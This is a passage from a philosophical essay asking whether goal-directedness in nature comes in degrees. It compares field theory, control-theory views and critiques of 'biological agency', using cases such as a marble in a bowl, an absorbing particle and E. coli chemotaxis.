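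This verdict depends partly on what we already know. Before anyone had derived the formula, a chemist might have learned a lot by supposing that the particle had a goal. Levin and Resnik's test therefore has the same difficulty as Nagel's remark about the pendulum before Newton. They would mind it less, because they treat claims about goals as hypotheses about how best to work with a system.

### If nearly everything has a goal

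Nagel thought that if every process that restores an equilibrium had a goal, the concept would be superfluous. A term that applies to nearly everything can't be used to tell things apart. Lee and McShea call this the problem of overbreadth, and field theory seems especially prone to it, since marbles and hurricanes have goals under the theory.

Those who think goal-seeking comes in degrees can point out that everything has a temperature, yet measuring temperature is still informative. They can also point to the thrown ball, which has no tendency to return to its path once deflected. McShea and Babcock add that if only living things have goals, we need to explain why goals appeared exactly when life did. They think a graded view encourages research into what lay between non-living and living things.

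The comparison with temperature works only if degrees of goal-seeking lie on one scale. The table shows how the same four cases rate on each measure.

| | Strays and returns | Directness of path | Levels inside it | Reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | Hardly at all | As direct as possible | None | Present only |
| Marble in a bowl | A little | Less direct if it circles | None | Present only |
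| Absorbing particle | A little more, because of jostling | Nearly straight over ten minutes | None | Present only |
| *E. coli* | Much more | About 20 times the direct distance | A shallow set | A few seconds of the past |

Lee and McShea could accept this disagreement, because they suggest that goal-directedness, like intelligence, may be composite. Their position is reasonable, but it means there may be no single answer to how goal-seeking the particle is. It also weakens the reply to Nagel, because saying that a marble has a very low degree of goal-seeking tells us less than saying that it returns after a push and has no parts that direct others.

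McShea and Babcock's challenge about the origin of life is a fair objection to Dobzhansky's view, which restricted purpose to living things. It doesn't affect people who identify goal-seeking with control, because they already accept that Watt's governor controls an engine and don't need to say that goals began with life.

### Direction without a goal

A gradient can explain which way something moves without making the top of the gradient its goal. Wind explains a leaf's direction, but we don't conclude that the leaf is trying to get downwind. Unlike the leaf, the particle returns to its course when it is near the peak, but the gradient still seems to explain its direction without any mention of a goal.

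McShea and Babcock would answer that direction also comes from outside in many cases where everyone accepts a goal. The mechanisms in a sunflower can turn its head, but they contain no information about where the sun is. If an animal bends the plant, the light determines which way the head has to turn to face the sun again. A modern watch corrects itself using signals from a phone, whereas an old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow. If direction from outside ruled out a goal, neither the sunflower nor the bacterium would have one.

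This is a good reply to the claim that goals come only from within, but it doesn't show that a gradient is enough. The same gradient can send two particles in opposite directions if their surfaces differ, and a mutant bacterium that can't relay the signal can't follow a gradient that guides its relatives. The goal, if there is one, must therefore depend on the particle or bacterium as well as on its surroundings. Levin and Resnik similarly consider fields in living tissue useful but insufficient, because cells also have to interpret them.

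Field theorists, who accept that a thing's own mechanisms matter, could say that the particle has a slight goal because the gradient and the particle's response together produce persistence and plasticity. This assumes that persistence and plasticity are enough for a goal, which the marble example gives us reason to doubt. We have a further reason to say that the sunflower has a goal, because the light only indicates a direction and the plant's own mechanisms do the turning. The particle, however, gets the energy and material for its movement from the uneven solution, as well as the direction.

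### Is there a research programme?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) make a more practical complaint in *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They take agency to mean a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that all organisms are supposed to share. Some biologists and philosophers have claimed that neither natural selection nor the mechanisms of physiology and development can explain this capacity. DiFrisco and Gawne call this idea theoretically unsound. They find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental research, and say that complex feedback mechanisms, which span many scales and evolve through natural selection, explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally applied to human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks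 implying that every living thing is secretly self-aware.

The science writer Philip Ball replied that DiFrisco and Gawne had "tilted at a broad target", though he agrees in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that claims as bold as the ones they describe would need strong proof. One can hold that organisms have goals without denying that natural selection can explain how they came to have them. Levin and Resnik expect to find a physical mechanism behind every goal-directed process, and Babcock and McShea appeal only to physical causes.

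Levin and Resnik also dispute the charge that goal language leads to no research. They say their approach produced discoveries about regrowth and development that nobody had made just by knowing the relevant genes and proteins. Being able to explain a discovery in chemical terms afterward doesn't mean chemistry would have led scientists to it. Their claim is plausible but hard to verify. Many of their examples come from work that Levin co-authored, and without knowing how other researchers would have approached the same problems, we can't tell how much the goal language contributed.

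The two sides may also be claiming the same successes. Levin and Resnik count control theory among the methods built around goals, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne offer feedback as an alternative to agency. Yi and colleagues used control theory to identify the integral feedback in *E. coli*, so either side could cite that discovery. It supports looking for feedback but doesn't show whether feedback explains a bacterium's goal or makes it unnecessary to mention one.

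Lee and McShea offer a more modest programme, which doesn't require anyone to believe in self-determining organisms. Their measures could help biologists compare species, find out which conditions make behaviour more persistent, or look for trends in evolution. But as they acknowledge, researchers who study moving cells already use a similar measure, the chemotaxis index, which divides a cell's progress up a gradient by the total distance it travels. For *E. coli* in the gentle gradient above, the index is about 0.05, and a biologist can calculate it without deciding whether the cell has a goal.
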